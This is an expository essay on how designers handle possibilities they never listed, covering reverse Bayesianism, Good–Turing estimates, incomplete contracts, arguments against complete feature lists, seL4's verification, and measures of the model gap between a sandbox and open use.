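When someone learns a fact, Bayes' rule removes the possibilities that conflict with it, but becoming aware of something new adds a possibility. Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, report a difficulty that the economist George Shackle raised in 1955. If a person has five hypotheses and thinks of a sixth, the probabilities of the first five must fall to keep the total at 1. Shackle doubted that probability was the right tool for such decisions.

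Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for making room. Suppose the robot's designer gives a probability of 0.6 to the cup being in the cupboard and 0.4 to its being in the dishwasher. Then the designer realizes that somebody may have left it in the garden, and gives that 0.1. The old possibilities share the remaining 0.9 in their old proportions, so 0.6 becomes 0.54 and 0.4 becomes 0.36. In general, for old possibilities A and B that exclude each other,

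P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

where P is the probability before the discovery and P⁺ the probability after it. Here both ratios are 1.5. If the designer later checks the garden and finds no cup, Bayes' rule restores 0.6 and 0.4, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism". If a discovery only divides an old possibility, as when the designer realizes that a cup in the cupboard may or may not have a spoon in it, the two parts still add up to 0.6.

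Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. They build the list of states from the available acts and their possible consequences, with each state specifying what every act would lead to. If the robot can lift the cup quickly or slowly, and the cup can arrive or break, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence, a spoon on the floor, increases the number to 3² = 9. One axiom requires that a person's preferences among gambles with known odds stay the same as the list grows.

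The rule fixes the ratio between the old possibilities but not the share of the new one. If the designer had given the garden 0.5, the other two would have become 0.3 and 0.2, which also satisfies the rule.

Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that even the ratio should sometimes change. Suppose you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Something similar happened with the radio waves in Layzell's laboratory. A high score looked like good evidence that a circuit was an oscillator rather than a useless tangle of transistors, until someone realized that such a tangle could also score well by amplifying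 radio waves.

The same can happen when a discovery only divides old possibilities. Suppose you think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, and then realize that it also matters whether its language is easy or difficult. You know the cinema's owner well enough to put the chance of easy language at 80 percent, and you expect thrillers to make up 70 percent of films in easy language and 30 percent of those in difficult language. The probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, although the rule requires it to stay at 0.5.

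A defender of the rule can divide the change into two steps: the new possibility first enters with the old ratios intact, and ordinary learning then adjusts them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps for anyone to learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but first revises the list of possibilities and then asks how to extend beliefs to it. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds when the discovery is not evidence for one old possibility over another. This makes it a sensible default for the cup in the garden, but somebody has to judge whether each discovery meets that condition.

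An agent who doubts its original probabilities can also appear to break the rule. In an example from Schipper, an agent is 99 percent confident in one set of probabilities and 1 percent confident in another, and acts on whichever it is most confident in. After a discovery, there are 100 equally good ways to extend the first set and only one way to extend the second. The agent is now 0.99 percent confident in each extension of the first set and 1 percent confident in the extension of the second, so it switches to the second and appears to break the rule. This happens because the agent acts on a single set, and an agent who averaged over all the extensions would keep the old ratio.

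### Reserving probability for "something else"

The designer could have allowed for unlisted places by assigning probabilities of 0.54 to the cupboard, 0.36 to the dishwasher and 0.1 to "somewhere else", known as a catch-all. After thinking of the garden, the designer would only have to divide the 0.1 between the garden and other unlisted places, and the other two probabilities could stay the same.

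Steele and Stefánsson doubt that it makes sense to have a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be. To define it, a person would need some grasp of all the possibilities, so that they could subtract the ones they can name. Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the person suspects they have left out. This seems enough for a designer, who can expect surprises without a theory of all possible worlds.

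The size of the reserve is harder to justify. Suppose the designer assigns a probability of 1 percent to "something else in the cup that could cause trouble". The rule for deciding whether to look also requires an estimate of the loss that thing would cause. A paper napkin may cause none. If the thing would crack the glass stove top, looking is well worth the time, provided that looking would reveal it. The designer has no basis for choosing between these losses, or for choosing 1 percent over 5.

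Evidence is little help in correcting the probability assigned to "something else". To update the probability of a spoon after hearing a rattle, the designer needs to know how likely a rattle is if there is a spoon, but nobody can say how likely a rattle is if there is "something else".

Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect discoveries they cannot yet imagine. In the extended theory, a person's choices reveal how likely they think such discoveries are and how good or bad they expect the results to be. For example, a designer who pays for extra padding on a robot but cannot name the accident it is for has such a belief. The choice doesn't show that the belief is correct. A more promising basis for such a belief is how often the person has been surprised before, which the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin used in a 2013 model.

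### Estimating surprises from a record

Suppose the cup robot makes 1,000 runs and somebody sorts them into kinds, such as an ordinary delivery, a dropped spoon or a handle caught on a drawer. Twelve of the kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials:

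12 / 1,000 = 1.2 percent

This estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of event that have not yet appeared. About one run in 83 should produce a new kind of event.

This works because the next run relates to the 1,000 recorded runs in almost the same way as each recorded run relates to the other 999. Of the recorded runs, 12 are of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 999, so 1.2 percent are surprises relative to the rest. The calculation doesn't use a list of possible kinds or a guess at how many there are.

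The estimate assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs resemble past ones, so a figure from a quiet kitchen may be wrong for a busy café. It would also be zero if no kind of accident had appeared exactly once, even though a kind that happens once in 10,000 runs has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first 1,000.

The estimate depends as much on how runs are sorted into kinds as on how they are counted. Someone who records only whether the cup arrived has two kinds of run, and will soon estimate a missing mass of zero even while spoons keep falling on the floor. Sorting Layzell's circuits by score alone would have grouped radio amplifiers with real oscillators. The estimate covers only surprises that somebody would recognize as new when they occurred, and it gives their probability but not how much harm they would do.

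Predicting how many new kinds will appear over a longer period is more difficult. A formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956 gives the number expected in a further t × n runs, after n runs, as

t N₁ − t² N₂ + t³ N₃ − …

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once, N₂ the number seen twice, and so on. It works well if the new period is no longer than the old one. For a period ten times as long, each kind that happened to appear three times adds 1,000 to the forecast, and the result soon becomes useless.

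In *Optimal prediction of the number of unseen species* (2016), Alon Orlitsky, Ananda Theertha Suresh and Yihong Wu stabilized the formula by giving less weight to the later terms. They proved that the new version can forecast accurately for t up to roughly the logarithm of n, and that no method can go much further without assuming more about how the probabilities are distributed. Because the logarithm grows very slowly, increasing the record from a thousand runs to a million only doubles the maximum ratio of forecast runs to recorded runs. A thousand test runs may therefore support a forecast for the next few thousand, but not for the next million.

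### Contracts with gaps

People who make contracts also face the designer's problem. Dekel and colleagues recount that when the economist Oliver Hart, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on contracts, arranged to have a house built, he did not foresee that city regulations would forbid the driveway where he wanted it. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in some circumstance that matters. They may not have thought of the circumstance, it may be too costly to describe, or a court may be unable to tell whether it has occurred. When a gap appears, the parties can renegotiate, ask a court to fill it, or leave the decision to whoever owns the property.

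Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that it may not matter if the parties to a contract can't describe events in advance. If they can foresee their possible payoffs and how likely each one is, they can sometimes write a contract that achieves as much as one that describes every event.

A simple example shows the kind of device this relies on. A family orders a robot that nobody can yet describe. The family and the maker foresee that it will be worth either $14,000 or $10,000 to the family. They also foresee that they will both know which on delivery, but a court will not. They want the price to equal the value. Under the contract, the family announces the value and pays that amount. If it announces $10,000, the maker may challenge this. The family then pays a $5,000 fine, and the maker must offer the robot for $12,000. If the family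 buys it, the maker also receives the fine. If the family refuses, the maker keeps the robot but also pays a $5,000 fine, and both fines go to a third party.

If the robot is worth $14,000 and the family claims it is worth $10,000, the maker will challenge the claim. The family will then buy the robot for $12,000, because it is worth more than that, but after paying the fine they will be $3,000 worse off than if they had told the truth. If the robot really is worth $10,000, the maker won't challenge, because the family would refuse to pay $12,000 and the maker would lose both the sale and $5,000. Both sides therefore do best to be honest, even though the contract contains only four sums of money and doesn't describe what makes a robot good.

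Maskin and Tirole assume that both sides can foresee the payoffs, will know the true payoff and be able to describe the goods when the time comes, and will carry out the contract even when it hurts them. They aimed their argument at economists who blamed incomplete contracts on unforeseen events but also assumed that the parties could calculate their expected payoffs when deciding how much to invest. The argument is strong against that combination but weaker as a description of people, who usually estimate payoffs by thinking of events. A designer who has never thought of the stove top has no reason to include a three-hour repair among the possible losses.

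Other economists questioned the remaining assumptions. If the family refuses the robot at $12,000, the maker still has a machine that the family would buy for less, so both have a reason to renegotiate. Papers published in 1999 by Ilya Segal and by Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that when the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and the number of possible goods is large, even the best contract may achieve little more than having none. Philippe Aghion, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that slight doubts about what the other side knows can lead the parties to be dishonest in such schemes.

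Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare the reward a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. In their example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone then puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because people read contracts together with laws, customs and a general sense of what an employer would want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers cannot expect to write complete rewards, and that AI systems need some way to fill the gaps using the norms of the people around them.

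The comparison explains well why rewards leave things out, but Maskin and Tirole's solution is hard to apply to robots. In their model, each party knows how much an outcome is worth to the other, and a fine works because each has interests of its own. The box-carrying robot has only its reward, which gives the vase no value. A designer can do something similar by staying available to judge outcomes the reward doesn't cover and having the robot ask before it does anything unusual. The cup robot would then have to recognize that lifting a cup with a spoon in it is unusual.

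## Arguments that a complete list is impossible

Layzell overlooked the radio waves and Hart overlooked the rules about driveways, but a radio engineer or a city planner could have told them about these. Some philosophers, biologists and AI researchers make the stronger claim that nobody could complete the list of features for an open environment, however much they knew. There are at least six arguments for this claim. Most of them prove something, but usually a narrower claim.

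### Predicates without end

The simplest argument has three premises:

1. Every object satisfies infinitely many predicates. (A predicate is anything one can assert of an object, such as "is red".)
2. A complete list of features has a separate entry for each predicate.
3. Nobody can write infinitely many entries.

The supply of predicates is endless. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin noted in 1985 that a plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Philosophers have invented stranger predicates. Fodor's "fridgeon" depends on whether a fridge is on, and Nelson Goodman's "grue" applies to green things before a chosen date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald found before that date is also grue, so it seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green", though the two statements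 conflict after the date.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman showed that generalizing from examples works only with the right predicates, and Fodor made much the same point about the law of inertia, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. Fodor called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. If that counts as a change, the law is no longer obviously true. Neither Goodman nor Fodor was trying to show that lists are endless.

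A theorem that Satosi Watanabe published in 1969 shows that counting cannot identify the right predicates. If every possible grouping of a cup, a mug and a hedgehog is treated as a predicate, there are 2³ = 8 predicates, including the empty grouping. The cup and the mug share two of them, the pair and the group of all three, and the cup and the hedgehog also share two. With n objects, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ groupings. Someone with no view about which groupings matter would therefore have to conclude that a cup resembles a hedgehog as much as a mug.

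The argument's weak point is its premise that each predicate needs its own entry. Three yes-or-no features give 8 states and 2⁸ = 256 predicates, and anyone who knows the three features can work out all 256. Even an infinite collection can have a short description, such as "all the points on this shelf." Longo, Montévil and Kauffman argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) that nobody can list the possibilities of evolution, but they accept that physicists describe infinite spaces in finitely many words.

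Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, gives a version of the argument that avoids this objection. Any description of a system sorts its possible states into groups and ignores the differences within each group. There are 15 ways to sort four states and 115,975 ways to sort ten, so for a finite system someone could in principle list them all. If each state is instead an endless sequence of zeros and ones, there are far more ways to sort the states than there are whole numbers. But a vocabulary that anyone can specify has at most one term for each whole number, and each description uses finitely many terms, so there are no more descriptions than whole numbers. Most ways of sorting the states therefore have no description in that vocabulary.

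No vocabulary can express every distinction in an infinite world. But Palessandro warns that most of these distinctions have no apparent physical meaning, and that a particular problem may need only a small family of them, which someone can list. The limit is therefore no obstacle to a designer who wants only the relevant features. Watanabe's theorem is a more serious problem, because it means that the designer has to get a standard of relevance from somewhere other than the predicates themselves.

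### A trillion states

Another argument starts from a list of features that is short and complete:

1. The result of an action can depend on the whole combination of features.
2. With n two-valued features, there are 2ⁿ combinations.
3. The designer has to examine each combination.

Forty yes-or-no features give 1,099,511,627,776 possible states. A computer that checked a million states per second would finish in about 13 days, but eighty features would take it 38 billion years. Jakovac and Telcs (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Cognitive Representation and Problem Solving*, give the example of a black-and-white image with a million pixels, which has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, too many for anyone to index one by one. They observe that a few coarser distinctions, used together like coordinates, can often replace one very fine distinction.

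Coordinates help because many features do not interact. If the forty features fall into ten groups of four, and features affect each other only within a group, the designer has 10 × 16 = 160 cases to examine. If problems can arise from any two features together but never require a third, there are 780 pairs with four combinations each, or 3,120 combinations in all. Each test run covers 780 of these, one for each pair, and nine well-chosen runs can cover all 3,120.

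The designer still has to know which features do not interact. The overload in Jackson's machine tool required three conditions at once (two motors starting and a full load), so runs that covered every pair of conditions might have missed it.

Even a moderately complicated environment has too many combinations of features for anyone to examine its states one at a time. A designer therefore has to rely on general claims that one thing does not affect another, as the logicians did with their frame axioms. But the number of combinations is no reason to think that the list is missing a feature, because all the trillion combinations of forty features are made from the same forty.

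### The modeler is part of the world

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant introduced the term "embedded agency" in 2018 for the situation of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game is outside the game and can know more than the game contains. A robot in a kitchen is made of the same stuff as the kitchen and takes up some of its space. This suggests the following argument:

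1. Whoever makes the model is part of the environment.
2. A complete model covers everything in the environment, including the modeler and the model.
3. A part cannot store as much information as the whole.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton described the "big world hypothesis", which is that the world is much bigger than the agent. They concluded that the agent may be unable to learn the best solution once and for all, and so should keep adapting.

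Earlier work tested this idea by artificially limiting an agent's memory or computing power. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent being part of its environment. In their formal model, the environment is a computation that can run any program, and the agent is a program running in a finite part of it. One such environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. They prove that such an agent, whatever its size, is in the same position as an agent that sees only part of an environment with infinitely many states.

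The color of a cell two steps ahead depends on the current colors of a 5 by 5 block of cells. A hundred steps ahead, it depends on a 201 by 201 block, or 40,401 cells. An agent that occupies 10,000 cells could not store the colors of that block even if it used its whole body as memory, unless the colors formed a pattern that could be stored in fewer cells.

The exception for patterns makes the premise about parts and wholes false in general. For example, one sentence can describe a checkerboard that covers an infinite grid. A model can also include itself without paradox, since programmers have long written programs that print their own text. The premise does hold for worlds that are irregular in detail, which surely include kitchens.

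Lewandowski and colleagues also show that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning. That result depends on the goal they give the agent, a measure they call interactivity, which rewards behavior that keeps getting more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's past. A cup robot has no such goal, so it might do very well after it stops learning.

A coarse model is often enough for a particular goal. A room contains about 10²⁷ molecules of air, but a thermostat controls its temperature using one number. No one inside the world can have a complete microscopic model of it, but this doesn't rule out a model that keeps every distinction relevant to a particular goal.

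Embeddedness causes more trouble when the designer forgets about it. In Layzell's laboratory, some unmodeled features came from the experiment's own equipment, including the oscilloscope used to observe the circuits.

### Uses nobody can list

Can you name all the uses of a screwdriver? The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman asks this question in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman, 2013). You can drive a screw with it, open a can of paint, wedge a door, or tie it to a stick and spear fish. You can then rent out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. Kauffman argues from two premises:

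1. The number of uses is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order, unlike the whole numbers.

Kauffman concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of an object or, in general, search for a new use, and that the frame problem therefore has no algorithmic solution.

Longo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evolution. The swim bladder, which keeps a fish from sinking or rising, evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them. A worm or a bacterium could then evolve to live only in swim bladders, a way of life that did not exist before. They argue that nobody could name all the changes of this kind that might happen to humans in the next three million years.

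The argument about the screwdriver has a gap, because a collection without a natural order can still be given an artificial one. A program could print every English text of up to 1,000 characters in alphabetical order. The output would contain every use of a screwdriver that anyone could explain in that space, including the fish spear and its rental terms, but the program could not distinguish those uses from the nonsense around them.

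Palessandro expresses this difference mathematically. In one illustration, there is an endless row of switches, each on or off, and a display that copies one switch at each step. An observer wants to predict the display. The list of features is complete from the start, with one entry for each switch, but a separate process decides which switch the display will copy next. If that process goes along the row in order, anyone can say in advance that every switch will eventually matter.

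Palessandro then considers a process that can run any computer program and selects a switch only if a corresponding program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so no algorithm can determine, for every switch, whether it will ever matter. The observer can discover that a switch matters by waiting until the display copies it, but no amount of waiting can establish that a switch will never matter.

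This could not happen in a finite system that follows fixed rules, because such a system must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Palessandro built the infinite system to make the point, and nobody has shown that a kitchen or the biosphere works like it. In that system, though, somebody can have the complete list and still be unable to tell which items will be relevant.

Kauffman's claim about searching for new uses is too strong for a simpler reason: a search can succeed without being complete. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to break about 4,000 everyday objects into parts, note each part's physical attributes, and derive what someone could do with it. For example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. The procedure produced more than 150,000 entries, roughly 37 per object. It is an algorithm that finds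 uses, even though its output is incomplete.

The ten language models that Qian and colleagues tested were worse at finding uses for objects on their own. They often chose a plausible object but the wrong part of it or the wrong physical mechanism, and their performance fell by more than 60 percent when they also had to identify the right part or attribute.

Nobody has a procedure that reliably identifies, in advance, everything in an open environment that will turn out to be useful. Palessandro's theorem shows that no such procedure could exist for some infinite systems. For ordinary environments such as kitchens, the better evidence is that people keep discovering uses they hadn't anticipated.

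### Whether algorithms live in small worlds

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and several colleagues use the difficulty of listing what is relevant to argue that living things do something no algorithm can. The argument in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) goes roughly as follows:

1. An algorithm works within a frame, a set of variables, actions and goals that somebody has defined.
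2. Defining a frame means picking out what is relevant.
3. The relevant features of a large world have no definite boundary and no property in common, so no formal rule picks them out.
4. An algorithm for choosing a frame would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
5. Organisms do manage to find what is relevant.

Some researchers conclude that organisms do not identify what is relevant by computation. On their account, a living cell has to keep manufacturing itself to stay alive, so things can be good or bad for it. That gives it goals of its own, and relevance depends on having goals.

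A computationalist, who thinks that cognition is a kind of computation, can reply that the regress would also prevent bacteria from detecting what is relevant to them. A bacterium distinguishes food from poison without first choosing a frame for choosing frames, because natural selection kept the bacteria whose chemistry responded to the difference. Training could do the same for a program by keeping the settings that respond to what matters. Jaeger and colleagues would object that people chose the training target, whereas the bacterium's goal is its own. This difference is real, but it does not prevent a program from finding what is relevant to a goal that people gave it.

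They also accept that an algorithm can mimic the process, but claim that it can never capture all of it. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved. The comparison partly weakens their case, since mathematicians prove a great deal in such systems. An incompleteness argument also doesn't establish how much the algorithm misses, which a designer needs to know.

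R3Con, the program that worked out whom Dracula killed, is a modest counterexample to the claim that an algorithm cannot choose a frame. Theologitis and colleagues did not tell it which categories to use. For the Dracula question, it separated deaths during the voyage from deaths in England and recorded each victim's name, the cause of death and the evidence. For other questions, it can use a graph or a hierarchy. People supplied the documents and the instructions, so a defender of Jaeger could count the entire procedure as one frame, but a frame that lets a program create new categories restricts it very little.

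Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, ask whether generative AI's output is merely unpredictable or includes kinds of things that nobody could have specified beforehand. Surprising output does not settle this, because a lottery draw is also unpredictable, even though anyone can list its possible results.

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm's world consists of its code, its data and the computer it runs on, and that the algorithm has access to everything in that world but can never get outside it. Jaeger expected AI systems to depend on people "to mediate their effect on the world" for the foreseeable future.

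That description fits a program that sorts a list of names, but not agents that act on the internet. Language models now browse the web, operate software and complete tasks that take hundreds of actions, as Qian and colleagues note. An agent buying a train ticket cannot know what a page contains until it opens the page. Another traveler may take the last seat while the agent is filling in the form, or the railway may have redesigned its website overnight. The agent is in a large world because nobody has listed the possible states, acts and outcomes in advance, yet it can complete the purchase without a person stepping in.

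Jaeger could correctly reply that the agent receives only symbols in a fixed format, through an interface that people built. But a fixed set of symbols doesn't make the world small, since twenty-six letters are enough to describe a spoon or something nobody has thought of yet. Jaeger's point about goals is harder to answer, since the agent buys the ticket at a traveler's request. Still, most employees pursue somebody else's goals in a large world, and an agent can do the same.

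### No certificate of completeness

Suppose that the designer of the cup robot has, through care or luck, listed every relevant feature of the kitchen. It seems that the designer could not know this. Longo and colleagues make the point about the environments that evolution might produce: "Nor could we know we had completed the list." The argument is quite general:

1. The designer can judge the list only by what anyone has observed so far.
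2. The same observations fit a world that has only the listed features and a world with a further feature that has had no effect yet.
3. Observations that fit both worlds cannot show which of them is the real one.

A thousand runs without a surprise do not show that a list is complete, because it may omit a feature that has not yet mattered, such as a loose shelf bracket that will give way on run 1,001.

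A designer may accept less than certainty. If surprises happened in 0.3 percent of runs, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent runs. Seeing none in 1,000 runs is therefore good evidence that surprises are rarer than 0.3 percent, as long as the kitchen stays the same.

The premise that observations are the only basis for judging a list is also false in some cases. Chemists are confident that no element is missing between hydrogen and uranium, although they have not searched the universe for one. An element's place in the periodic table is the number of protons in its nucleus, which is always a whole number. Chemists know an element for every whole number from 1 (hydrogen) to 92 (uranium), so there is no place for another. Their confidence in the list comes from a theory of what elements can exist. The theory could be wrong, but it rests on far more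 evidence than the list does.

The argument shows that nothing in a list can establish that the list is complete. That assurance has to come from something else, such as a theory, or from a person with the authority to decide what counts, as when someone sets the rules of a game. For the possible contents of a cupboard, for example, no one has such a theory.

### Features that matter only to a stronger agent

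A paramecium and a porpoise both live in water. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the tiny paramecium has to drill its way through what is, at its size, a thick syrup. The porpoise hardly feels the thickness and needs a streamlined body instead. A list of the features of water that was complete for one of them would be useless to the other. This leads to an argument with two premises:

1. Whether a feature is relevant depends on what the agent can do.
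2. The designer does not know everything that the agent can do, or will be able to do later.

It follows that a list can be complete for the agent the designer has in mind and incomplete for the one in the kitchen.

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordances" for the actions that surroundings offer an animal. *Towards a logic of affordances* (Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues, 2025) treats an affordance as a relation among an actor, an object and an environment. On that approach, a designer who has recorded what every object in every room offers one robot still has no record of what those objects offer a different robot.

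Suppose the family keeps its Wi-Fi password on a note on the fridge. The note is just background to a robot that can recognize only cups, but a robot that can read and send messages could use it to get online. The designer may never have listed the note, and that omission could not have done any harm with the robot that recognizes only cups.

The designer can limit the agent's abilities instead of predicting them. An arm that is 80 centimeters long and bolted to the counter cannot reach farther than that, whatever program controls it. This is often the best available answer, but the designer has to know what the hardware can do. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds (2017)* discusses how simulated organisms could evolve sensors that their designer never programmed. This requires a component with properties in more than one domain that can act as a bridge between them. The tracks on Layzell's circuit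 board were a physical example, since they carried current and also served as an aerial.

The objection to this argument is weaker than the objections to the others. A limit on the agent's abilities restricts only the abilities it covers, and a long record of safe runs with a weak agent is poor evidence about a feature that only a stronger agent could use.

### Chess

The arguments are weakest for a game like chess, whose inventors decided what exists. A complete description of a chess position gives the contents of 64 squares, whose turn it is, which special moves remain available, and enough of the game's history to apply the rules about draws. Anyone can invent further predicates, such as "has a bishop on Napoleon's favorite square", but they make no difference to the game. There are about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, too many to list, but a few pages of rules generate them all. No player can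 hold the whole game in mind, but coarse judgments are good enough to play well. Nobody needs to look for undiscovered kinds of piece, because the rules specify them all.

Neither new uses for the pieces nor differences between players can add a feature to a chessboard, because every new idea consists of legal moves. Players still discover things to do with a bishop, and no one has a list of what remains to be found. Relevance also depends on the player, since a weakness that takes twenty moves to exploit matters against a grandmaster but not against a beginner.

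All this applies to chess as a set of rules. Those rules don't cover the hall, the clock or the players' telephones at a tournament, or the other files on a computer running a chess program.

Chess also has a simple proof that covers cases nobody has listed. Suppose the columns and rows are numbered from 1 to 8, and each square is given the sum of its two numbers. When a bishop moves k squares diagonally, each number goes up or down by k, so the sum changes by 2k, by −2k or not at all. An even sum therefore stays even and an odd one stays odd, so a bishop never leaves the color it started on. The proof uses only the bishop's square and the way it moves, so it holds in every game, wherever the other pieces are and whatever the players plan.

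### A proof about programs nobody has written

Engineers have done something similar for seL4, a working microkernel. A microkernel is the small program at the center of an operating system that controls which other programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a mathematical specification allows.

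Nobody could have listed every program that people might run on the seL4 kernel, and Klein and colleagues' proof does not require such a list. In the proof, a program may change its own memory in any way or send the kernel any request. The team proved that certain conditions hold once the kernel has started and still hold after it handles any one request, so the conditions must hold after any number of requests. Within the model, this is true even if an attacker much cleverer than Klein's team wrote the program.

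The method relies on a conservative abstraction, a simplified model that permits at least everything the real system can do. Let α be the rule that converts a real state into a simplified one, as "forget everything except the color of the bishop's square" does in chess. The designer has to establish two things:

- If the real system can go from state s to state s′, the simplified one can go from α(s) to α(s′).
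- The simplified system can never get from its starting state to a bad state.

Every possible history of the real system then has a simplified counterpart, and none of the counterparts reaches a bad state. As long as α never maps a bad state to a harmless one, the real system cannot reach a bad state either. This holds even if α leaves out infinitely many details that nobody has identified.

If a robot carries cups in a closed box, its designer can prove that nothing from a cup will land on the floor without deciding whether the cup holds a spoon, tea or an ant. In Layzell's case, a conservative model would have added an arbitrary small signal to every track on the board, without specifying radio as a source. Nobody could then have proved that a high-scoring circuit was an oscillator, and that failure would have been a useful warning.

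The condition about going from s to s′ has to hold for everything the real system can do, which again raises the question of whether the designer has listed every relevant feature. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as specified, including that memory changes only when something writes to it. In 2014, researchers showed that on some memory chips, rapidly and repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. "Reading a row leaves the other rows unchanged" is a frame axiom, and it is false on those chips. The proof remains valid, but its conclusion does not apply to a computer with such a chip.

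Several of the six arguments apply to Rowhammer. It put an ordinary operation to a new use, since an attacker could change memory by reading it. The weakness was already in the chips, but it mattered only once somebody knew how to exploit it. A computer had checked every step of the seL4 proof, but checking the proof could not have revealed that an assumption about the hardware was wrong.

The seL4 team publishes its assumptions, including some it knows are false in places. A later proof shows that programs cannot read each other's secrets from memory, but it doesn't cover what one program can infer from how long another's operations take. Meltdown and Spectre, attacks published in 2018, obtained secrets from many common processors by measuring such delays.

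A designer could make the abstraction more conservative by allowing any bit of memory to flip at any moment. That would cover Rowhammer and any similar effects not yet discovered, but the designer could then prove almost nothing about the kernel, because its own code might change at any time. The cup robot's designer has the same difficulty. If the cup may contain anything, it may contain something that burns through the box. To prove anything useful, the designer has to rule that out, which is possible only by assuming something about what people keep in their cups.

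## Whether the gap must widen in open use

A designer who assumes that nobody keeps anything corrosive in a cup can make this true in a practice kitchen by choosing what goes into the cupboard, but in a family's kitchen the family decides what goes there. Whether the model gap must therefore widen whenever an agent moves from a sandbox to open use depends on how one measures the gap.

### Three measures that can disagree

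Consider one episode, such as one trip with a cup. Let N be the number of unmodeled features, q the chance that at least one of them matters during the episode, and E the expected loss they cause. If feature i matters with probability pᵢ and then causes a loss Lᵢ, and the features act independently,

q = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_N L_N

A feature that never matters adds one to N and nothing to q or E.

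Suppose the cup robot's designer overlooked five features of the practice kitchen, such as a loose floor tile and a lamp that dazzles the camera. Each matters in 4 percent of runs and causes a 60-second delay when it does. The Smiths' kitchen has none of these faults, but the designer overlooked 100 other features there. Ninety-eight of them, such as the color of the shelf, never matter. The other two, spoons in cups and napkins caught on handles, each matter in 1 percent of runs and also cause a 60-second delay. The Joneses' kitchen is the same, except that the spoon lands on a glass stove top and causes a three-hour delay.

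| | Practice kitchen | The Smiths | The Joneses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted features | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Omitted features that do damage | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance per run that one matters | 18.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected loss per run | 12 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 108.6 seconds |

When the robot moves from the practice kitchen to the Smiths', the number of omissions rises twentyfold, but the chance of trouble and the expected loss both fall to about a tenth of their practice-kitchen levels. At the Joneses', the chance of trouble is just as low as at the Smiths', but the expected loss is nine times as high as in the practice kitchen. The figures are invented, but one such case is enough to show that more omissions need not mean more trouble, and that less frequent trouble need not mean a smaller loss.

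An expected loss also needs a baseline. Theorists usually compare an agent with the best possible one, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that an agent can fall short of the best and still do good. Their baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. If the robot saves each family 90 seconds a run before counting accidents, it still leaves the Smiths better off overall but the Joneses worse off.

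Falling below that baseline is not yet a catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase does so. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a second reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this might be a random arrangement of blocks where a player had been building a city. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

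V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

where V∅ is the value without the agent and V⊥ the value of the unrelated course of events. In one of their small examples, V∅ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had to lose.

### More things and more combinations

One argument for widening compares two lists:

1. Everything the designer left out about the sandbox is also present outside it.
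2. The open environment contains further objects and people, and the designer has left out something about some of them.

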